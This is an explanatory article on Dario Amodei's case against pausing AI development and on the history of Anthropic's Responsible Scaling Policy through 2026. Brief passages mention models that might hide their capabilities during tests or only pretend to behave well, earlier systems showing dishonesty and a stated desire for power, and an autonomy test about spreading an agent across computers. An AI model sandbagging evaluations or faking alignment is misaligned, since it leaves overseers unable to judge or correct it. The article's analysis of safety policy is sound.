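# Dario Amodei's case against pausing AI development without concrete evidence of danger

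## What Amodei argued in 2023 and 2024

Dario Amodei is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In 2023 and 2024, while campaigners urged AI companies to stop training more powerful systems, he argued that the worst dangers of AI were real but that existing models did not yet pose them. He wanted restrictions to tighten when tests showed that models had become that dangerous. By 2026 he was calling for slower progress because he thought there was now evidence of these dangers, though he still rejected a halt. Whether his early position was sound depends largely on two claims, that nobody could make a pause work and that in 2023 it was too soon to try.

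### The pause letter and the meaning of a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered every important developer, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. It noted that society had "hit pause on other technologies" whose effects could be catastrophic.

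Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged two days later that some people had maliciously added false names and that not every signatory agreed with the whole text.

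PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, went further. Its members wanted governments to agree by treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems, with no fixed end date, until developers knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

Amodei was an awkward opponent for these campaigners because he shared much of their alarm. He had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of GPT-4. After leaving, he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues, who believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power to train them, but that this alone would not give the models good values. He had also signed a public statement on the risk that AI poses to humanity. Yet Anthropic was training frontier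 models, the most capable general models of their time, and the letter was addressed to companies like it.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "pause" means. A general pause is a halt to training more powerful models across all developers, regardless of what any one model has been shown to do. A unilateral pause is a halt by one company or country with no promise that others will follow. A conditional pause begins or ends when a condition stated in advance is met. These can overlap. The letter's signatories wanted a general pause with a minimum length, while PauseAI wanted a general pause that would end only when a condition was met.

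Amodei's statements in these years weigh against an immediate general pause, but not against slowing down as such. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he later recalled that his own company, Anthropic, had delayed the release of the first Claude by roughly six months because its staff were unsure of the model's safety. This was unilateral restraint, but it applied to release, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would have stopped training.

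### The record from July 2023 to November 2024

The earliest statements come from a conference in July 2023, which Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces. The journalist Jeremy Kahn asked how much people should worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Amodei said of such risks, "They're not happening today," but added that they were real. He said that bias and misinformation were already present, that in a couple of years models better at science and engineering could help people do "very bad things", and that later models would act on their own and might be hard to stop. "I don't think we should freak out about these things," he said, and a few minutes later he put the chance that AI would "go wrong" at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

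At the same event, Amodei advised governments to base regulation on where the technology would be in two years, not on what was happening now, because robust regulation would take that long to build. So he wanted lawmakers to start before the danger appeared and have the restrictions ready when it did.

On 25 July he made the case more fully to a subcommittee of the United States Senate. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) raised what he called an obvious question: why would someone who believes the risks are so severe develop the technology? He answered that the benefits, such as faster treatments for cancer, cheaper energy and better education, would be profound if people could manage the risks. He also argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others. If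 the United States relinquished AI, he wrote, it would "simply hand over its power, risks, and moral dilemmas to adversaries".

That last answer is the closest he came in 2023 to saying that a pause could not work, but it is not very close. He was talking about relinquishing a technology altogether, while the letter's signatories had asked for a six-month pause. A country with a lead of a year or more could stop for six months and still be ahead, so his answer applies to the letter only if the lead was short or if a brief halt would in practice become a long one.

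The testimony centred on a study of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI models could supply the weapon-making steps that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models could fill in some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably, and Amodei called the results "the first, nascent signs of risk". Extrapolating from them, he wrote that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

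Amodei could call the models of the day tolerable and the deadline urgent because he thought AI was progressing quickly. He proposed a rough measure of an AI system's power, which multiplied the number of chips used in training by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, those rates imply a six- to twentyfold increase each year, or roughly thirtyfold to four-hundredfold over two years, so a finding that today's model is safe would soon not cover the newest models.

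As a remedy, he recommended requiring developers to test new models at regular checkpoints during training, to find dangerous abilities before training went too far, and again before release. Developers could not sell a model that failed. He wrote that because AI systems were so hard to control, strict standards could well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first to pass. Unlike the letter's signatories, who wanted every laboratory to stop at a fixed level of power, he wanted a developer to stop when its model failed a test.

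No senator asked Amodei about the letter. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, brought up a pause himself and dismissed it: "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law officers. The hearing's most direct statement that a pause was impractical therefore came from Blumenthal and should not be attributed to Amodei. Bengio, who had signed the letter, testified beside Amodei. In his opening statement, he asked for licensing, more safety research and countermeasures against rogue AI, but did not mention a pause.

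In his answers at the hearing, Amodei told the senators to aim for working restrictions by 2025 or 2026, with some chance that they would be needed in 2024, and said that without them "we're going to have a really bad time". He also conceded that models would sometimes, perhaps repeatedly, pass tests and later turn out to be unsafe, so he supported a power to recall models after release.

About two weeks later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a two-hour conversation that discusses slowing down but doesn't mention the pause letter. Patel asked what Anthropic would do when its rivals were spending ten billion dollars on a single training run. Amodei said the company could drop back from the frontier, or find the money and accept the trade-offs. Another possibility, he said, was that models might be approaching serious danger by the time training became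 that expensive, and that this might lead to "unilateral or multilateral or government enforced decisions not to scale as fast". He said Anthropic would support such decisions and that he hoped things would go that way.

In that answer he accepted slowing development, whether by one company, several companies, or law, if danger was near, and he thought it was fairly near. He said the models of 2023 mostly could not supply the missing steps in a biological attack, and when they could, they sometimes made things up, "which is the thing that's keeping us safe". He expected "a real problem" in two or three years, though he said "it could be 50-50".

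The same interview offers the best support for the idea that a pause would achieve little. Amodei told Patel that safety research depends on powerful models, and described scaling and safety as "two snakes that are coiled with each other". In 2018, while at OpenAI, he and his colleagues had written about a training method called debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them. The idea was easy to come up with but hard to put into practice, because the models of the time could not argue coherently enough for a human judge to learn anything from them. He later saw the same pattern in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where researchers had begun to use strong models to explain how weak ones work.

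If he was right, researchers who stopped at the level of GPT-4 would soon run short of things to learn. But he never drew that conclusion about a pause in the interview, and other remarks in it give a reason to want more time. He said that developers were "not very good" at controlling even the systems they already had, and he hoped that within two to three years they would get better at telling good models from bad ones and at training models to behave well. These remarks are consistent with the idea that a pause would soon leave little to learn only if most of the learning has to come from models that did not yet exist.

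Patel also asked Amodei about OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, which Amodei had worked on, at first for fear of misuse. By 2023 the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous seemed laughable. Amodei defended the decision as an attempt to set a norm of caution under uncertainty, but he granted that people also judge the organisation making the announcement, and ask whether it is credible or produces hype. This concern about credibility became more important over the next year.

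In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of commitments that ties required safeguards to what its models can do. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Amodei in April 2024 for The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* In his introduction, Klein said Amodei expected the AI systems of science fiction within two to five years, and thought they would be so powerful that people like himself should not be trusted to decide what the systems would do. The wording is Klein's, but Amodei did distrust companies, and he said so again that autumn.

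In November 2024, after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, Amodei discussed it on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said that he had felt positively about the final version of the bill and that some jurisdiction needed to pass a law like it. He argued that nobody could trust the companies to keep to voluntary plans, and that it would not help if three companies out of five behaved safely while the other two did not. He was talking about safety practices, but the argument applies equally to a unilateral pause, since the reckless companies would carry on.

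Amodei had hardly changed his view of how dangerous existing models were. He recalled his forecast to the Senate, said that things had "proceeded apace", and maintained that the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. He described the risks as "like ghosts", absent for now but approaching fast. He therefore told Fridman that "it's actually dangerous to cry wolf", because if someone declares a model risky and people can see that it is harmless, they will discount the next warning. For this reason, Anthropic did not want to place "very onerous burdens on models that are not dangerous today". Doing so would antagonise people, and Anthropic would lose its place in the conversation.

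He described how he thought a badly designed law would cause this. A company has to hire ten lawyers to fill in forms and run a battery of tests on a system that clearly threatens no one, so its managers conclude that talk of safety risks is nonsense. After six months of this, opposition grows, and the result is "a durable consensus against regulation". Amodei addressed the warning to advocates of regulation, who he thought were too ready to cheer for any rule.

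The transcript supports the worry about heavy burdens, but Amodei was talking about regulation such as SB 1047 and the design of Anthropic's own policy. Applying his point to a pause is a short further step, since a ban on training is a heavier burden than any paperwork or testing requirement. Advocates of a pause can reply that the letter's signatories did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. They asked laboratories not to train anything stronger, and the harmlessness of an existing model does not show that its successor will be harmless. It is also hard to know how much a pause would have damaged credibility. GPT-2 is one case of caution that came to look foolish, but Amodei offered no example of a safety rule that led to a lasting backlash.

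His alternative was a commitment of the form "if the model can do this, then we must do that". Developers would "clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous", with a margin of safety so that they did not notice the danger too late. He said he would not be surprised if Anthropic's models reached the next danger tier in its policy during 2025. He wanted legislation that year too, and said he would be worried if it ended with nothing done. "I'm not worried yet," he said, because the risks had not arrived, but time was running short. He also told Fridman that Anthropic would certainly release more powerful models, and that if it did not, "we've deeply failed as a company". A listener may fairly consider that commercial interest when weighing his judgment that it was too early to stop.

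### The argument in premises

The following case against a general pause combines points Amodei made across these appearances. He did not present it as a single argument in any of them.

1. A general pause cannot be made to hold. For 2023 and 2024 this is largely reconstruction, from his sentence about handing AI to adversaries and his remark about reckless companies. The blunt version is later. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview of August 2025, he said of stopping or pausing the technology, "I think it's just not possible."
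2. Present models are not dangerous enough to justify a general pause, and the time gained would be of little use. The judgment about danger is his own, and he repeated it from July 2023 to November 2024. The judgment about time is a reconstruction from what he told Patel about safety research and powerful models.
3. Stopping has real costs. Amodei named the medical and economic benefits himself, but he was answering the question of why anyone should build AI at all, so their weight against a delay of six months is an inference. In the 2025 interview he came closer to the cost of delay when he spoke of relatives who had died of diseases that doctors could cure a few years later.
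4. Restrictions triggered by capability act when danger appears. This is close to his own wording on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It assumes that tests will reveal the danger in time. He had told the Senate that the science of testing was in its infancy, and he told Fridman that more capable models might deliberately hide what they can do.

Therefore, a general pause is the wrong policy now. The conclusion, too, is a reconstruction, and its last word matters.

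The claim that a pause cannot hold, if true, counts against a general pause however dangerous the models become, and it may count more as the reward for cheating grows. The claim that present models are not dangerous enough could stop being true as models improve. Amodei expected that to happen roughly two to three years after his Senate testimony, between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026. After that, by his own forecast, the case against a general pause might have to rest on whether anyone could enforce it, what its downsides would be, and whether the restrictions he preferred had taken effect.

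## Anthropic's alternative of restrictions triggered by capability

When Amodei described his if-then rule to Fridman, Anthropic had been working under a written version of it for more than a year. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023, six months after the pause letter (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, were developing the general idea of such policies, and ARC Evals advised Anthropic on the text.

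Staff decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for them, and compare the results with a threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must hold back until matching safeguards are in place. It needs containment safeguards, mainly security against theft, to continue training, because a stolen model is dangerous even if the company never releases it. It needs deployment safeguards before it can let people use the model.

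### The levels and the tests

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe; examples are a chess program and a language model from 2018 | None |
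| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too weak or unreliable to matter in practice; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines and textbooks, or early signs of an ability to copy itself and operate alone | Security that most attackers other than states are unlikely to defeat; no release until experts try and fail to extract seriously dangerous help |
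| ASL-4 | No definition, only a guess: the main source of a major national security risk, an ability to survive and spread in the real world, or a massive boost to a malicious AI programme | No settled safeguards, only a sketch that included security against states and positive evidence that the model would not undermine its developers |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before any ASL-4 model, and so on. It admitted this was like "building the airplane while flying it".

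Anthropic defined the lower levels in specific terms. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a program that spread a language-model agent across poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning line if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to replace them.

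Anthropic had to test its models whenever their "effective compute" grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic also had to test every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning line early enough that a model at the line would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

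Suppose a model at 1 unit of effective compute falls just short of the warning line. The dangerous level is at about 6 units, and the next test is due at 4. At that test the model is past the warning line, but its effective compute would still have to grow by half to reach the dangerous level, so staff have time to investigate. But if the true margin between the warning line and the dangerous level is threefold, the model becomes dangerous at 3 units, before anyone tests it again. The scheme therefore depends on Anthropic's ability to estimate that margin.

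If a test triggered the alarm and the containment safeguards were ready, staff would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise they would stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, they would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, they would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put the containment safeguards for it in place. If the model had already crossed into the next level between tests, they would immediately lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete the weights.

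The first RSP provided for a unilateral, conditional pause of no fixed length, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one.

### The case for scaling policies in 2023, and the case against

Amodei presented the policy to governments and other companies at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he said that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase in Anthropic's testing schedule comes every eight months, or sooner as algorithms improve. He argued that this made general progress predictable, but that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power.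 He proposed testing frequently and deciding in advance how to respond. He described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute.

The comparison with a pause is mostly implicit in these remarks. If nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear, a six-month halt may well end before it does, but developers can repeat a test at every step. Anthropic had been more direct when it announced the RSP that September. It said the policy might force the company to pause, but staff could end the pause by solving the safety problem, which gave them a reason to solve it. Meanwhile, they could use the strongest models of one level to develop safeguards for the next. This is a good argument against a halt of fixed length, but it has less force against PauseAI's proposal, which also had a condition for ending.

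Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, took up that point in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), an essay that gave his personal views. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, and could push companies to write that condition into their scaling policies. He also argued that companies would more readily agree to stop later, under stated conditions, than to stop immediately, and that governments could then make the commitments mandatory.

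In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky supported scaling policies for a different reason. He saw them as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the danger could accept. He wrote that he would have the whole world pause if the decision were his alone, but he was unsure whether a pause that only some developers joined would help. He too had close ties to Anthropic. He disclosed that he was married to Daniela Amodei, its president, and he later joined the company himself. But his argument doesn't support the claim that a pause was premature, because he thought the world was already unprepared.

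Simeon Campos, the founder of the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, criticized the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that in established risk management, people first set the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given size, then show that their system stays below it. Anthropic had specified capabilities and safeguards but no such probabilities. Campos also objected to the term "responsible scaling" because it assumes that scaling can be responsible, and suggested calling the policies voluntary safety commitments.

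Anthropic could fairly reply that any number would have been a guess, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, as there is for aircraft failures. That explains the omission but doesn't answer Campos's main complaint, because without a limit that outsiders can check, the company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Critics were also troubled that Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above undefined, since the worst dangers would come from models at those levels. Anthropic replied that a detailed rule for systems nobody had built "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". In March 2025 it partly filled the gap, adding a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons and two thresholds for AI research. But in the same revision it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, which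 had been its answer to the critics. Its reason, which may well be true, was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an essay from the months after the summit, argued that Anthropic had something approaching a responsible policy for releasing models, but that no company had come close to one for deciding which models to train. The first restrictions triggered by capability, in 2025, tested Anthropic's approach to release far more than its approach to training.

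### What happened when Anthropic applied the policy

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and the company conceded that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk to its models' safety.

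A test can miss an ability because the testers did not try hard enough to find it. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps, extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and removing the sixfold margin. It said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is a reasonable defence. But the first version's arithmetic was reassuring because of the sixfold margin, which the company had found it could not measure.

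The 2024 revision also required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, where previously they had looked for a failed test. This requirement became important on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

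In a trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

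Anthropic made this decision because it could not rule out danger. That is more cautious than the rule Amodei had given Fridman six months before, which was to clamp down once developers could show danger. The decision also shows that a company can act on suspicion without stopping development. Anthropic released the model after adding classifiers, AI systems that screen questions and answers for help with such weapons, and limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because these safeguards were ready, the episode is little evidence of whether the company would have halted training without them.

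It also illustrates the objection that Anthropic judges itself. Eight days earlier, a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had taken effect, with a narrower ASL-3 security standard. The company no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic rewrote the standard just before it had to meet it.

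A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the first RSP, and the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board. Anthropic has since added outside review, which is required when a risk report covers very advanced models and leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements. The chief executive and the scaling officer still decide whether the risk is acceptable, but the board and the trust must also approve a report if its case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

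### How the promise to stop changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models for which it could not yet meet the required safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, with one exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

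Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it widened the exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

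Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In the latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the more demanding recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models advanced enough to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

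- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

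Neither condition holds in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in an April 2026 revision that it remains free to do so.

The company's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

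Critics had said from the start that one company's rule does not bind its rivals. Amodei answered with the race to the top, his term for competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, Amodei (2026) explained that he asks recruits who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The idea of a scaling policy did spread, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the spread of these frameworks did not give Anthropic enough confidence in its rivals to keep its own promise to stop.

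The rewrite angered many people who had followed the policy closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw value in any laboratory's safety promises. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that it had been easy to see the RSP as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic answered on LessWrong, where the post also appeared, that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

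The policy's text supports the employee's claim about the power to revise, since the first version stated that power explicitly. It gives less support to the claim about rivals, because the 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency, not ordinary competition. The critics are also right that a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is a weak reason for others to give up on a pause. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei answered him publicly. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

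One threshold in the new version is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automated research could plausibly explain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

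Under the 2023 rules, the company would have had to stop training if it crossed a capability threshold without the matching safeguards. The 2026 version instead sets out a programme of work that includes ambitious security research, detailed logging of AI development, systematic checks on how the company's models behave and outside review of the results. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Twenty days later, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

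## The claim that a pause was premature

A pause can be premature because existing models are not yet dangerous or because people have no good use for the time it gains. Amodei judged the models of 2023 and 2024 tolerable, but the pause letter's signatories wanted to stop GPT-4's successors. His judgment therefore does little to show that a pause was premature unless the extra time would also have been wasted.

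Amodei defended that second point most directly three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for slower progress, but wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, when the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argued that models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment risks was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By contrast, he called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

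### What people could have done with the time

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the pause letter, gives this defence some support. The company wrote that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. It also said that some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, which Amodei had found hard to test on weak models.

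But the document also describes research that did not need stronger models. Anthropic planned to deliberately train small models to be deceptive and plan strategically, to study these traits in systems too weak to do harm. Its researchers hoped to measure how the traits changed as models grew and so predict when they would emerge. Its interpretability researchers had already found a mechanism in small language models that seemed to explain much of how a model learns from examples in its prompt. Anthropic also reported that existing systems had shown dishonesty and "a stated desire for power".

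The comparison with bacteria goes too far. It is also an odd one for a former biologist to make, since biologists first learned much of how genes work by studying bacteria. Amodei has good grounds for saying that researchers learn more from a month with a strong model than from a month with a weak one, but that doesn't mean they would have learned little from six months with GPT-4.

The letter's signatories had also answered his question. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and developers to help policymakers speed up regulation. This work depends more on how much time is available than on how capable the models are. If a pause in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, safety researchers would have gained six months with GPT-4 but no extra time with each later model. Legislators and treaty negotiators would have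 had six more months before each new model arrived. But if companies had kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, they might have caught up afterwards and erased much of the gain.

Amodei accepts in the September essay that society needs time to deliberate, and lists this among the benefits of slowing down now. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, partly explains why he thought slowing down would not have helped earlier. He wrote that AI in those years resembled a consumer app or cryptocurrency to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, and that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything but leave it alone. On this view, governments would have let the six months pass without acting. That may be right, but it is a claim about the politics that the letter was trying to change.

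Another doubt is that a pause might change who builds the next models, as well as when they build them. In the 2026 exchange around *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critic of the sceptics insisted that the point of a pause is "to buy time to improve the situation". The sceptic called this fair, but thought the industry's present financial and corporate structure might not survive a halt.

### Writing rules before the risks take shape

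Amodei made a similar argument about law in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act destructively on its own, but nobody knew exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He argued that legislators who wrote detailed rules then would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the main dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

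His evidence was Anthropic's experience with the RSP. When a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, he wrote, it will very likely spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on requirements of little value and find that its list omits some of the biggest risks. He said that Anthropic had seen this happen several times. The 95 per cent figure is illustrative, but the company's repeated revisions of the RSP fit his account. He added that a company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

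California's SB 1047 tested this argument in 2024. A State Assembly committee analysis described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Developers who spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued a developer whose plan was inadequate, even if no harm had occurred.

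On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would not support the bill in that form. It objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", saying that a new field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement" and that its own staff had found many ambiguities in the RSP when they first applied it to a product. It proposed that the state require developers to publish safety plans and be honest about them, but not dictate their contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic called such catastrophes "still hypothetical", though its proposal would have let the state step in against an imminent one.

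Legislators adopted many of the company's amendments. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this. Amodei signed this letter. Hank Dempsey, a policy employee, had signed the July letter, though Amodei later referred to both as his own. In the August letter, Anthropic still objected that the attorney general could seek a court order "before any harm has occurred", calling this power a "vector for overreach".

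Anthropic objected to the state setting and enforcing the details of safeguards, but neither letter opposed acting before harm occurred, since the RSP itself required safeguards in advance. The dates in the August letter create a problem for the company's objection. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one year, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two. If both of the earliest estimates had proved right, a dangerous model could have existed for a year before the company thought detailed rules appropriate, leaving published plans and the threat of liability to prevent misuse in the meantime. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Amodei disagreed with people who thought liability was enough to ensure safety. By then he wanted regulation as well.

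The argument about law also applies poorly to a pause. A list of required tests can miss the real danger because its writers have to guess what the danger will be. A halt to training requires no such guess, and a six-month halt expires before it can become outdated. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues more broadly against worrying about bad rules. She says that badly aimed regulation usually slows AI down by accident, and that the harm from this is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. Her argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and it doesn't address Amodei's fear that burdensome rules would turn people against all regulation.

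### Evidence that comes late or misleads

Anthropic itself had given a strong reason not to wait for proof of danger. In March 2023, it divided possible futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. The company warned that the worst of these "might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful systems existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that people should always act as though they might be in such a scenario unless they had sufficient evidence otherwise.

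A model that has learned to behave well and one that is only pretending to can give the same answers in a test. Anthropic wrote that telling them apart seemed "nearly impossible" by other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, notes that Amodei still acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The good behaviour of the 2023 models was therefore weak evidence about their successors, and good results in 2026 are not conclusive either.

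Anthropic responded by looking harder for evidence, and it argued that researchers had to use large models to show that large models were dangerous. A developer would therefore have to build a model to find out whether it should have been built. The RSP addressed this problem by advancing in steps and testing at each one, which works if danger grows gradually and the tests detect it.

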